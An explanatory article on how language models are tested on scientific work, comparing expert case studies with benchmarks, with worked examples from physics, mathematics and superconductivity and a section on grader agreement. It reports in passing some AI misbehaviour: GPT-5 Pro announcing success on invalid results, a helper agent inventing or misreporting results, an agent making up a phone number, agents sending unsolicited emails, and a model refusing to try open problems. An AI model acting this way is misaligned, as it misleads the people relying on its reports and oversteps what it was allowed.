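# Expert Case Studies and Benchmarks for Testing Language Models on Science

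## What expert case studies and benchmarks are, and what each can show

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The most capable ones, usually called frontier models, now answer research-level questions in physics and biology, write scientific software and take part in research. Evaluators have two main ways to test how well such a model does science. In an expert case assessment, specialists give the model a few problems from their own field and judge its work in detail, mostly in words. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and it produces a number that evaluators can use to compare models. The two methods support different kinds of claim, and it is easy to claim more than the results of either can support.

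### One question, two methods

Someone might ask whether a language model can do plasma physics. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Physicists work with plasmas in inertial confinement fusion, where a powerful laser or other driver compresses a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse.

Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tried the question on GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such cases, includes his account. Spears wanted to know how the fuel's density should rise between the hot centre and the surrounding cold layer so that the burn spreads outward most easily. He asked for a simplified model with no moving material, with terms for heat conduction, heating by fusion products and radiation loss, and for a search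 over the shape of the density ramp. GPT-5 Pro chose sensible equations and familiar physical data. In minutes it wrote code that Spears estimated would have taken him a few working days.

GPT-5 then did badly at tuning the simulation. The simulated fuel had to sit on the margin between a burn that dies and one that runs away, and Spears spent hours adjusting it himself. He wrote that GPT-5 was "a bad designer" that returned empty, noisy or invalid results and announced success. When he pressed it about a bad result, it often produced a sophisticated repair. Spears and the model ended with a map of how burn speed varies with the shape of the density ramp, and a theory of why a gentle initial rise works best. His qualitative verdict was that the model was strong at setting up the problem, weak at steering it, and useful only to a physicist confident enough to reject a wrong answer.

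*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in the same field. Specialists at Los Alamos National Laboratory prepared 250 questions with reference answers, on topics from plasma frequencies to laser optics. The team had 22 models answer every question three times without internet access, then scored the answers out of 100 using a rubric, which is a written list of what an answer must contain with points for each part. In October 2026 the team reported scores of 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 63.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Readers can't tell from the score of 69.2 how Claude Sonnet 5 behaves when a simulation returns nonsense, or from Spears's long session where GPT-5 Pro would have ranked among the 22 models.

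### Existence, rate and comparison

An existence claim is a claim that a model can do something at least once under stated conditions. Spears's case supports the claim that GPT-5 Pro, with an expert steering it, can help build a plausible simplified model of fusion burn. One case is enough to establish this if the record is complete and the result survives checking, regardless of failures elsewhere.

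A rate claim is the claim that a model succeeds on a stated share of a defined class of tasks. A single case is almost no help in assessing such a claim. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. Someone who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they write up only one success, readers can't tell the model from one that never fails.

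Repeated runs on a benchmark can show how often a model succeeds and whether its failures cluster on particular questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four times on each of 116 physics questions. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, and physicists had first removed the defective ones. Single attempts succeeded 78.7% of the time, and at least one of the four attempts succeeded on 91.4% of the questions. A reader who mistakes the second figure for the first will expect too much of the next attempt. If the model had the same 78.7% chance on every question and each attempt were independent, at least one of four would succeed on 99.8% of the questions. The actual figure was well below that, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. A specialist who tries one problem in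 one session can't tell whether it is one of the many that the model nearly always solves or one of the few that it nearly always misses.

To support a comparison claim, that one model does something better than another, researchers must test both models on the same tasks under the same conditions, with enough tasks and conditions to compare them. Giving each model one hard problem is not enough. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that results can vary more between runs of a single model than between models.

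A benchmark can show how often models succeed and how they compare, but only on tasks like its own. In the fusion benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first overall and Inkling Small second. On the 32 questions about the properties of plasmas, however, Inkling Small scored 77.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.8. A gap of that size on 32 questions may be due to chance, but a reader interested only in those properties would have picked a different winner from the same data. Radha and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as a leaderboard for fusion work, and say that good answers to their questions do not imply expertise in the field.

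### Elicitation

Neither method easily shows that a model *cannot* do something, because results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, thinking time and retries an evaluator uses to get a model's best work.

Another case from Bubeck and colleagues shows how much the expert's prompting can affect the result. Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, had recently worked out the symmetries of the equation for an unchanging wave around a rotating black hole, meaning the transformations that turn one solution into another. He asked GPT-5 Pro, which had no access to his paper, to find them. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a fresh session, Lupsasca first asked the same question for flat, empty space, which the model answered correctly in about ten minutes. He then repeated the black-hole question word for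 word, and the model answered it correctly after 18 minutes.

An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a failure. The later success shows only that the model can find these symmetries after being given a related, easier problem. That warm-up was an intervention, meaning help from a human during the run, and the human who chose it already knew the answer. Lupsasca concluded that the warm-up mattered, and he may well be right, but he reports only one run with it and one without, and a second attempt without it might also have succeeded.

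Benchmark scores also depend on elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), shows that one model, s1, scored substantially higher on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when it had more computing time for each answer. The report also notes that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the examples in a test, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system lacks an ability. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to look for average performance under ordinary conditions, which bears on what a user will get, or best performance with generous help, which bears on what may soon be common.

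### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to infer it from answers to imperfect questions. Kearns (2025) applies it to language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, noting that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on one particular set of problems. The link between score and ability is often weak. A multiple-choice test of physical reasoning may reward shortcuts that let a model pick the right option without reasoning about physics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

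Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put the problem in a form that shows why more data does not cure it. Classical test theory, developed for human examinees, writes an observed score as

φ = θ + ε

where θ is the true ability and ε is an error that averages to zero and has nothing to do with ability. On that assumption, averaging over enough answers removes the error. For language models they propose something closer to

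φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here s(x) is the shift caused by the wording of the question, r(h) the shift caused by settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, and g(c) the shift caused by the surrounding context, such as standing instructions. These shifts are systematic, so an evaluator who asks the same question in the same words a thousand times will precisely measure ability plus the effect of those words. Only varying the wording, settings and context can separate them. Much of elicitation works by changing h and c, which is why two honest teams can report different scores for the same model.

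Construct validity is also a problem for expert cases. Spears's session tested GPT-5 Pro together with a physicist who knew where the interesting region lay. It is a fairly good test of what such a physicist can now do with the model in an afternoon, but it has poor construct validity as a test of the model alone.

### Knowledge, calculation and prediction

Doing science takes several abilities, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Knowledge is command of established facts, concepts and equations. Calculation means working a problem through to the correct number and units. Prediction here means saying how an experiment will turn out when the model cannot have read the answer.

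Models do not do equally well on the first two. On *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a benchmark of nuclear science, they did better on true-or-false items than on complex numerical ones. Part of that gap comes from the format, since random guessing would get about half of the true-or-false items right. The fusion benchmark showed the same pattern, and guessing cannot explain it there because all but one of the 250 questions required a written answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 71.2 on that benchmark's qualitative reasoning questions and 58.9 on numerical calculation, which was the hardest type for every model. The two types have different rubrics, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a user who had checked only the model's explanations would have trusted its calculations too much.

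Testing prediction requires results that are unpublished or that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. A question about an earlier published result tests memory as much as foresight. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, therefore treated predicting new data as a separate role from generating data that match known findings. The models reproduced known overall effects from the literature, which a system could do from its training data.

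In the GPT-5 collection, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, reports that GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted the outcome of an unpublished experiment. The experiment found that briefly blocking sugar metabolism while preparing CAR-T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cancer, made them better at killing cancer cells. This is a real prediction, but it is only one, and the experiment had perhaps three possible outcomes (better, worse, no change), so a guess would be right fairly often.

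An evaluator also can't judge how well a model handles a whole research project just by adding up its scores on the project's individual questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes models that showed promise on whole discovery projects even where they had scored low on those projects' questions.

### Where the methods come from, and the dispute between them

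Shared test sets are the older tradition in this field. Kearns traces the convention to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted the practice of having developers train a system on one part of a dataset and report its accuracy on a part held back. Even critics of benchmarks, such as Kapoor and colleagues, credit the practice, citing the statistician David Donoho's view that it was the "secret sauce" of fifty years of progress.

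The best-known early expert exploration of a frontier language model is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. Pareschi (2023) took that study as a starting point for *Abductive Reasoning with the GPT-4 Language Model*, and describes its approach as a turn away from standard metrics and towards the way a cognitive psychologist assesses a person. Pareschi interviewed GPT-4 about a murder investigation, a medical diagnosis and the fate of the universe. Cosmologists and astrophysicists judged the last interview impeccable, but Pareschi still wanted a quantitative study of many more cases to complement the interviews. Tests borrowed from psychology can also mislead. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) collects examples of models that pass standard tests of understanding other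 people's beliefs but fail after subtle changes to the story's wording.

Kearns writes that asking a model some questions and coming away with an impression is "neither very scalable nor scientific". The person asking chooses the problems, marks the answers and decides which sessions to publish, whereas outsiders can rerun a public benchmark. Bubeck and colleagues concede that their results may depend on fine details of the prompts and can be hard to reproduce. Kearns's objection is close to decisive against using anecdotes to claim how often a model succeeds. It has much less force against a claim that a model succeeded at least once, if the transcript is published and others can check the result, because a correct proof stays correct however the session was chosen or prompted. Kearns also criticizes benchmarks, at greater length, and grants that there is strong anecdotal evidence of a powerful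 advance.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks miss what matters most at the frontier. Developers can train for any task that is precise enough to score automatically, so scores can overstate real ability. They can also understate it, such as when a system fails a login check unrelated to the skill being tested. A task that costs thousands of dollars per run will never appear in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. They propose keeping benchmarks and adding close study of a few long, real tasks, which they call open-world evaluations. They accept that these evaluations cannot cleanly rank models.

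Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and performance in real use the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. In another, models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, but their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable versions. The report draws on evidence from before December 2025, and models can now do some of the things it said they could not. Its explanation that tests leave out much of the complexity of real work has held up better.

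Benchmark scores can also understate how well models solve well-posed problems. After physicists working with Ansari and colleagues corrected wrong answer keys, faulty grading and ambiguous questions in six physics benchmarks, the scores of frontier models rose steeply. The same team then set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, but the agents had not fully solved any of them by September 2026.

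## Running an expert case study

An expert case study is an experiment with a very small sample, and the specialists who run it make most of the important choices before the model starts writing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) documented one such experiment in unusual detail in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser and a command line. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 of model usage. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work on a six-point conference scale, from strong reject to strong accept, and gave scores of 2 and 1.

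### Before the first prompt

The evaluator starts by writing down the claim that a success would support, including whether it concerns the model alone or the model working with an expert. Otherwise, people will interpret the same result in incompatible ways. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) that a team of Claude agents built for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, but it produced less efficient code than the standard compiler does even with its optimizations switched off. The project hadn't made clear whether it was testing sustained work or production-quality software, so enthusiasts saw months of skilled engineering done in days, while critics saw something well short of a professional compiler.

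The next step is to choose the problem, before anyone sees how the model does on it. If evaluators try a model on many problems and write up only its successes, they overstate its ability, even if each account is accurate. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) are open about such selection in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which describes several mathematics papers to which Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, contributed. Three of these papers grew out of unexpected successes in a wider test, where the agent made no progress by itself on most problems. The team also ran Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. The organizers released the problems on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later, so no AI company influenced which problems were included. Using unpublished problems also prevents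 a model from looking up the answers, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers.

The evaluator then writes a reference solution and the criteria for a pass. A grader who has not yet decided what a good answer must contain can easily mistake a fluent answer for a good one. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 candidate solutions they could mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 relied on unintended readings of the wording, which often made the problem trivial. The success rate was 31.5% or 6.5%, depending on whether a pass required answering the intended question, a criterion that an evaluator could easily leave unstated. An open problem has no reference solution, but the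 evaluator can still write down what a valid answer must contain and who will check it.

Pass criteria can distort the work too. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a conference paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing to publish. One agent was supposed to design a method for detecting shifts in a model's input data. After its early attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had been trying could work. The team concedes that the lack of an option to report having nothing to publish may have encouraged this.

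The expert also needs to settle the prompts, model version, thinking time and tools in advance. An expert who keeps rewording a question until the model gets it right has supplied part of the answer, perhaps without noticing. For FirstProof, Feng and colleagues pasted in the problem statements unchanged and used a prompt written beforehand to check and extract the solutions. Small differences in wording can affect the answer. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* that a model asked to prove a false conjecture will often produce a confident but hollow argument. They recommend asking it to "prove or refute" the statement.

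A dry run tests the setup so that the evaluator does not mistake a broken tool for a lack of ability. In an early pilot, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could not use their agent software effectively, so they switched to Opus 4.8. In further trials, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote badly with extended reasoning turned off, and often timed out with reasoning at the maximum, so they chose a setting in between. These trials used the same two research questions as the main runs, and the team revised its instructions based on the results. If the agents had then succeeded, readers could have wondered how much the team had tuned the setup to the test. The agents failed even with that advantage, so the tuning does little to weaken the result.

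Finally, the evaluator decides how many attempts to allow and how much to spend on each. An evaluator who keeps retrying until an attempt succeeds will eventually have a success to report. Even a second attempt can add to the total. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice on the ten FirstProof problems, with a different underlying model each time. By majority expert opinion, one run solved four problems and the other five, and together they solved six.

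Collecting predictions at this stage also helps, because results tend to look obvious afterwards. Twelve of Kirgis's collaborators made forecasts before they saw any results. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical trouble expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. In fact, the agents debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug.

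### During and after the run

During the run, the evaluator records what the human did in each intervention, and when and why they did it. Without that record, readers will credit the model with the expert's ideas. Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions. They patched a bug that had been crashing sessions, extended the deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite unreadable drafts. These interventions helped the agents but gave them no information about the research questions.

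OpenAI's FirstProof results show why a case study should record any guidance people give the model. OpenAI proposed solutions to six problems, and experts consider five of them correct. The company said its staff had given the model some guidance but did not say what it was. The five solutions therefore can't be compared with the six that the Aletheia agent produced without help.

For mathematics, Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a table that lists each human request and each model contribution in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. One of their cards covers a paper on networks in which neighbouring points cannot both be occupied. A human asked for an inequality, and Gemini Deep Think proved it. A human then posed a harder extension, and Aletheia outlined a proof containing the crucial ideas. The human authors worked out the details and found simpler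 arguments for some parts. Feng and colleagues class this as collaboration, the middle of three levels, between mainly human and essentially autonomous work. Such a card takes a minute to read and prevents most misunderstandings about who did what, but a sceptic will still need the transcript to check whether a request contained a hint.

Checking the work means comparing it with the reference solution, rerunning any code and going through each step of a proof, preferably with help from someone who did not run the session. For agents, it also means reading the logs, the full record of what the agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that only logs show how and why an agent reached its outcome.

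Reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations, as the same 2026 paper points out, but it is slow. Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours on it, according to their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found five cases where a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had been told to double-check its helpers, had caught all five, so the finished papers showed no trace of them.

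The last step is to publish the transcripts, the costs and the failures. Readers can use the costs to rule out some explanations for a failure. For example, both Opus 4.8 runs left more than half of the model budget unspent, so lack of money does not explain the poor papers. The team also repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults.

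### A better bound for gradient descent

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI ran one of the simplest cases in the GPT-5 collection on 20 August 2025. It concerns gradient descent, the basic method for minimizing a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ)

Here ∇f is the gradient, which points uphill, and η is the step size. Suppose f is convex, or bowl-shaped, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. A recent paper examined which step sizes guarantee that each drop in f is no bigger than the one before. The first version proved this for η up to 1/L and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved it for η up to 1.75/L.

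Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the condition without adding assumptions. After about 17 minutes it returned a proof for η up to 1.5/L. Write gₖ for the gradient at step k and Dₖ for the drop in f between steps k and k+1. The model combined three standard inequalities for functions of this kind to get

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) ‖gₖ₊₁ − gₖ‖²

The right-hand side cannot be negative when η is at most 3/(2L), so the drops never grow. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

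Bubeck wanted to see whether the model could get from the first version to the second. It fell short, as Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge, covering two-thirds of the distance from 1/L to 1.75/L. The case holds up well in other respects. Bubeck says that this was the first paper he tried, so he had no failed attempts on other papers to leave out. He used a single prompt, which he published, and gave no further help. He judged the paper too recent to be in the training data, and he checked the model's reasoning traces to make sure that it had not found the second version on the web. The model's answer also suggests that it had not seen that version, since it would presumably have reported 1.75/L if it had.

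The case is good evidence that GPT-5 Pro could, by itself, make a modest improvement to a new theorem. Bubeck thinks the improvement would have taken some specialists hours and most of them days. But he chose the theorem already knowing that it could be improved, which a researcher who uploads an arbitrary recent theorem would not know. A stricter test would mix theorems that can be improved with theorems that are already optimal, and count how often the model claims to improve the optimal ones.

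The collection also has a subtler selection effect, because it gathers cases in which GPT-5 contributed to research, and a failed first attempt might never have appeared in it. Bubeck adds in one sentence that OpenAI's internal models, running for a few hours, derived the optimal 1.75/L without access to the paper. He gives no prompts or number of attempts for that result, so it is much weaker evidence than the session he documented.

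### The symmetries of a black hole

Alexandru Lupsasca's black-hole equation, whose symmetries GPT-5 Pro found only after a flat-space warm-up, is

∂ᵣ[Δ ∂ᵣψ] + ∂ₓ[(1 − x²) ∂ₓψ] = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a²

where ψ is the wave, M is the black hole's mass, a measures its spin, r is a radial coordinate and x is the cosine of the angle from the axis. Physicists care about its symmetries because they help to explain why, in general relativity, a steady tidal pull does not deform a black hole.

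The warm-up gave away more than it might seem to. Define two new coordinates, ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x. In these coordinates the black-hole equation becomes

∂²ψ/∂ρ² + (1/ρ) ∂ψ/∂ρ + ∂²ψ/∂z² = 0

which is exactly the flat-space equation that Lupsasca used as the warm-up. Anyone who knows the flat symmetries and spots the substitution can translate them directly. For example, shifting a flat solution along the z axis gives another solution, and rewriting that shift in terms of r and x gives one of the three symmetries that Lupsasca wanted. He mentions a coordinate change of this sort as one way in which the model may have reached its answer. The model still had to find the substitution or do the full calculation, but by then it had already solved the same problem in another form.

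The case shows that the model failed confidently once on its own, and that it can reach the right result with an expert who knows the answer. It helps least with the situation a working scientist would most like to know about, in which the expert does not know the answer. Lupsasca could tell that the first reply was wrong because he had already derived the symmetries. Someone who had not might have believed the model and dropped the subject.

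However, the warm-up required no inside knowledge. Setting the mass and spin to zero is a natural step for a physicist, and Lupsasca suggests starting from simplified problems in general. Evaluators could test this approach by fixing the rule for simplifying in advance and applying it to a range of equations, including some with only trivial symmetries. They would run each equation several times with the warm-up and several times without it. The operator should not know the answers. Lupsasca published his prompts, timings and conversation, so others can at least repeat his case.

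### Google's Gemini case studies

Woodruff and colleagues worked mostly on open problems, where nobody could steer the model towards a known solution. In their February 2026 collection, researchers brought questions from their own fields, mainly theoretical computer science, and most used an internal Google version of Gemini Deep Think. But the collection presents successful collaborations, and the researchers who chose the problems also wrote the accounts. It describes typical failures without saying how often they occurred, so it is evidence that such collaborations can succeed, but not of how often they do.

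The researchers' checks were strongest where the result was easy to verify. In one case, they gave the model a 2015 paper on assigning items to agents as the items arrive, and asked it to find and solve an open question in the paper. The model picked a conjecture that one average can never exceed another, and built a counterexample with three items and two agents in which the averages are 20.43 and 20.30. The researchers verified the arithmetic independently, and a reader can check it by hand using the six possible orders of arrival. Repeating the session is harder because the researchers chose not to disclose the part of the prompt that called for mathematical rigour.

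In another case, the model reviewed a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. It found that a definition in the preprint required two short summaries of a proof to match every time, but the construction made them match only with high probability. Two outside cryptographers confirmed that this gap was fatal to the main theorem. They also noted that the model had raised other, less relevant complaints, which a reader would have to sort through. The preprint's authors helped write the account of the error, which is strong confirmation that it was real.

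The fullest account of errors comes from a team trying to extend a theorem about chains of simple predictors, each of which sees only part of the data. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to carry the result over from predicting numbers to sorting items into two classes. The model proved a useful first lemma, made a mistake in the next one, which the team fixed, and then gave an incorrect proof of the main theorem that relied on a new assumption. In a fresh session with a stricter prompt, it proved that theorem correctly. The team asked for a less artificial assumption and believed the new proof, but when they asked the model to look for flaws, it found one they had missed. Its suggested repair led to an unreasonable assumption, so the team worked out a better one and told the model which lemma to use. The model then completed the proof.

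Describing Gemini as having either proved the theorem or merely assisted would be badly misleading. The whole team had accepted a flawed argument, which shows why a single expert's approval is a weak check.

Woodruff and colleagues report other recurring failures, such as reversed inequalities, dropped constraints and misapplied theorems. Sometimes the model recognized a question as an open problem from the paper it had been given and refused to try. Researchers avoided this by removing the paper and giving the model only the definitions and the statement. An evaluator who took the refusal as evidence of inability would have been wrong, because it resulted from how the model was prompted.

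### Open-world evaluations

Open-world evaluations are case studies of agents working on long, real tasks, often with live websites and services. Evaluators step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, and judge the work mainly by reading logs. Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX to run these evaluations regularly, and the study by Kirgis and colleagues is part of it. Their main strength is that evaluators can spend heavily on a single task to find out what an agent can do at its best. This can give institutions early warning of abilities that may soon be common and cheap to use.

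For its first evaluation, the team asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. Humans intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the team's own requirement to approve the release, or a software crash. The other intervention was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details the team had given it.

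The logs contained details missing from the outcome and the list of interventions. For example, the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The logs also showed that building and submitting the app cost $25 of the bill of about $1,000, and that nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes without being told to, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Apple's approval was also a weak test of quality, since the published app had a sound switch that did nothing.

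Kapoor and colleagues draw six recommendations from this run and earlier evaluations. The procedure above includes five of them: specifying the ability being measured, documenting interventions, analysing and releasing logs, doing dry runs and reporting costs. The sixth is to monitor the agent in real time, for example with a second agent that flags odd behaviour. The team discovered the invented phone number only when they later reviewed the logs. Agents in AI Village, a long-running project in which they pursue open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

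Expert case studies have limits even when done well. Teams running similar evaluations may get results that are not comparable. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts alongside a best case, where that is affordable. Expert reviewers are scarce, and they may miss something important in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Interventions make it harder to separate the agent's work from the helper's. The same task may also be easier a year later because someone has posted a solution online.

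For a claim that agents can do something, the most serious of these problems is the blurred line between the agent's work and human help, and a careful record of interventions largely solves it. A claim that agents *cannot* do something depends more on the evaluators' choices. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They released the expert reviews, the survey responses, and the logs for the paper that has since become public, so that others can look for misinterpretations. They hope to include people who disagree with them in the core team for future evaluations.

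## Grading answers with a panel of experts

In a panel evaluation, every system answers the same questions and several experts grade the answers using the same criteria. The scores can then be compared across systems, whereas the opinion a specialist forms by trying out a model is hard to average with a colleague's or compare with an opinion of another model. Panel scores still depend on the graders and their instructions as well as on the models.

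### From verdicts to a score

The panel first agrees on the questions and asks every system in the same words. It then writes a rubric, which can be a checklist for each question, with a point for each fact or step, or a set of general criteria, such as completeness or use of evidence, that apply to every question. Checklists take longer to write but leave graders less room to disagree. General criteria can reward a good answer that nobody foresaw, but each grader has to decide alone how well an answer must meet them.

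Graders should work blind, without knowing which system wrote which answer, because a model's reputation can affect its grade. Removing the names may not be enough, because systems have recognizable habits. In *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), lecturers graded computer science exams without seeing the models' names. They could still tell a model from a student, because the models wrote long answers that sometimes repeated the question, while students usually wrote by hand.

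At least two experts should grade each answer, or a good sample of the answers, before they discuss them. With one grader, nobody can tell a bad answer from a harsh marker. The panel can then measure how well its members agree. Suppose two experts each accept or reject 50 answers:

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 30 | 7 | 37 |
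| First expert rejects | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 38 of the 50 answers, or 76%. But both accept most answers, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, is defined in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each expert accepts. The first expert accepts 74% of answers and the second 70%, so by chance both would accept 0.74 × 0.70 = 51.8% and both would reject 0.26 × 0.30 = 7.8%. That makes Pₑ 0.596, and

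κ = (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.41

The experts therefore achieved about 41% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, acknowledges that these labels are arbitrary. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 50 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7.

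The experts' totals would have hidden all this. One expert would have reported that the model got 74% right and the other 70%, although they disagreed about 12 of the 50 answers. That disagreement matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which questions the model gets wrong, though it may not matter to a reader who wants only the overall score.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people grading GPT-5's answers to open-ended mathematics questions agreed 70% of the time, yet kappa was 0.00. This can happen if one grader accepts every answer and the other accepts 70%. A panel should publish the full table of grades, or at least the raw agreement next to kappa. For grades on an ordered scale, such as bad, ok and good, a weighted kappa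 penalizes a disagreement between good and bad more than one between good and ok.

Low agreement among the experts may mean that the rubric is vague, which the panel can fix by discussing practice answers, rewriting the rubric and grading new answers. It may also mean that the experts disagree about the science, which rewriting the rubric won't fix.

### Twelve experts on superconductivity

Cuprates are copper-containing compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, up to about −140 °C. Physicists discovered this in 1986 and still disagree about the cause, so a newcomer faces thousands of papers and several partial theories. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could guide such a newcomer.

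Twelve experts wrote 67 questions. Some have an agreed numerical answer, while others ask for the evidence on a disputed idea. The team also collected the papers cited in 15 review articles the experts recommended, and added 28 recent ones. A language model identified 1,726 of the resulting 3,279 papers as experimental.

Four of the six systems (GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5) answered from their training and web searches. The other two, NotebookLM and a system the team built, drew on the 1,726 curated papers. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers questions about documents the user supplies. The team's system could also retrieve figures.

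Nine experts graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 2 for good, 1 for ok and 0 for bad on each of four criteria: balance between competing views, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and supporting evidence. Each expert graded answers to only some of the questions. The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all the systems on that question and criterion, so a harsh grader could not lower the scores of just one system. Two experts judged the relevance of images from the two systems that regularly supplied them.

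NotebookLM scored highest on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence, with a statistically significant lead over each of the other five systems on all three criteria. The team's own system beat Perplexity on images. The published accounts conflict on succinctness. The 2025 paper gives NotebookLM a slight advantage, but in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (2026), Venugopalan and Kim, who both worked on the study, call it the least succinct.

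Guo and colleagues overstate how firmly their data support their conclusion that grounding answers in curated papers improved them. The team's own system used the same papers, yet on comprehensiveness it did not differ significantly from any of the four web-based systems. On evidence, it apparently scored below GPT-4o, Perplexity and Gemini, since NotebookLM's lead over it was far more significant than NotebookLM's lead over those three. NotebookLM clearly did best, but its prompt may explain part of its lead, because the team had told it to summarize the major points of view, which is close to what the graders scored as balance. The paper doesn't report how closely the graders agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the smaller gaps comes from differences in taste.

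The experts' comments are more informative than the scores. All six systems satisfactorily answered a question that had a definite number as its answer, but they did much worse when they had to connect experiments. For one question, they had to give evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material would change phase at absolute zero. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. The database contained key papers that didn't mention quantum critical points by name, and the systems failed to identify them as relevant. Such an answer might get a 1 for comprehensiveness on a three-point scale, but the score wouldn't show why it fell short.

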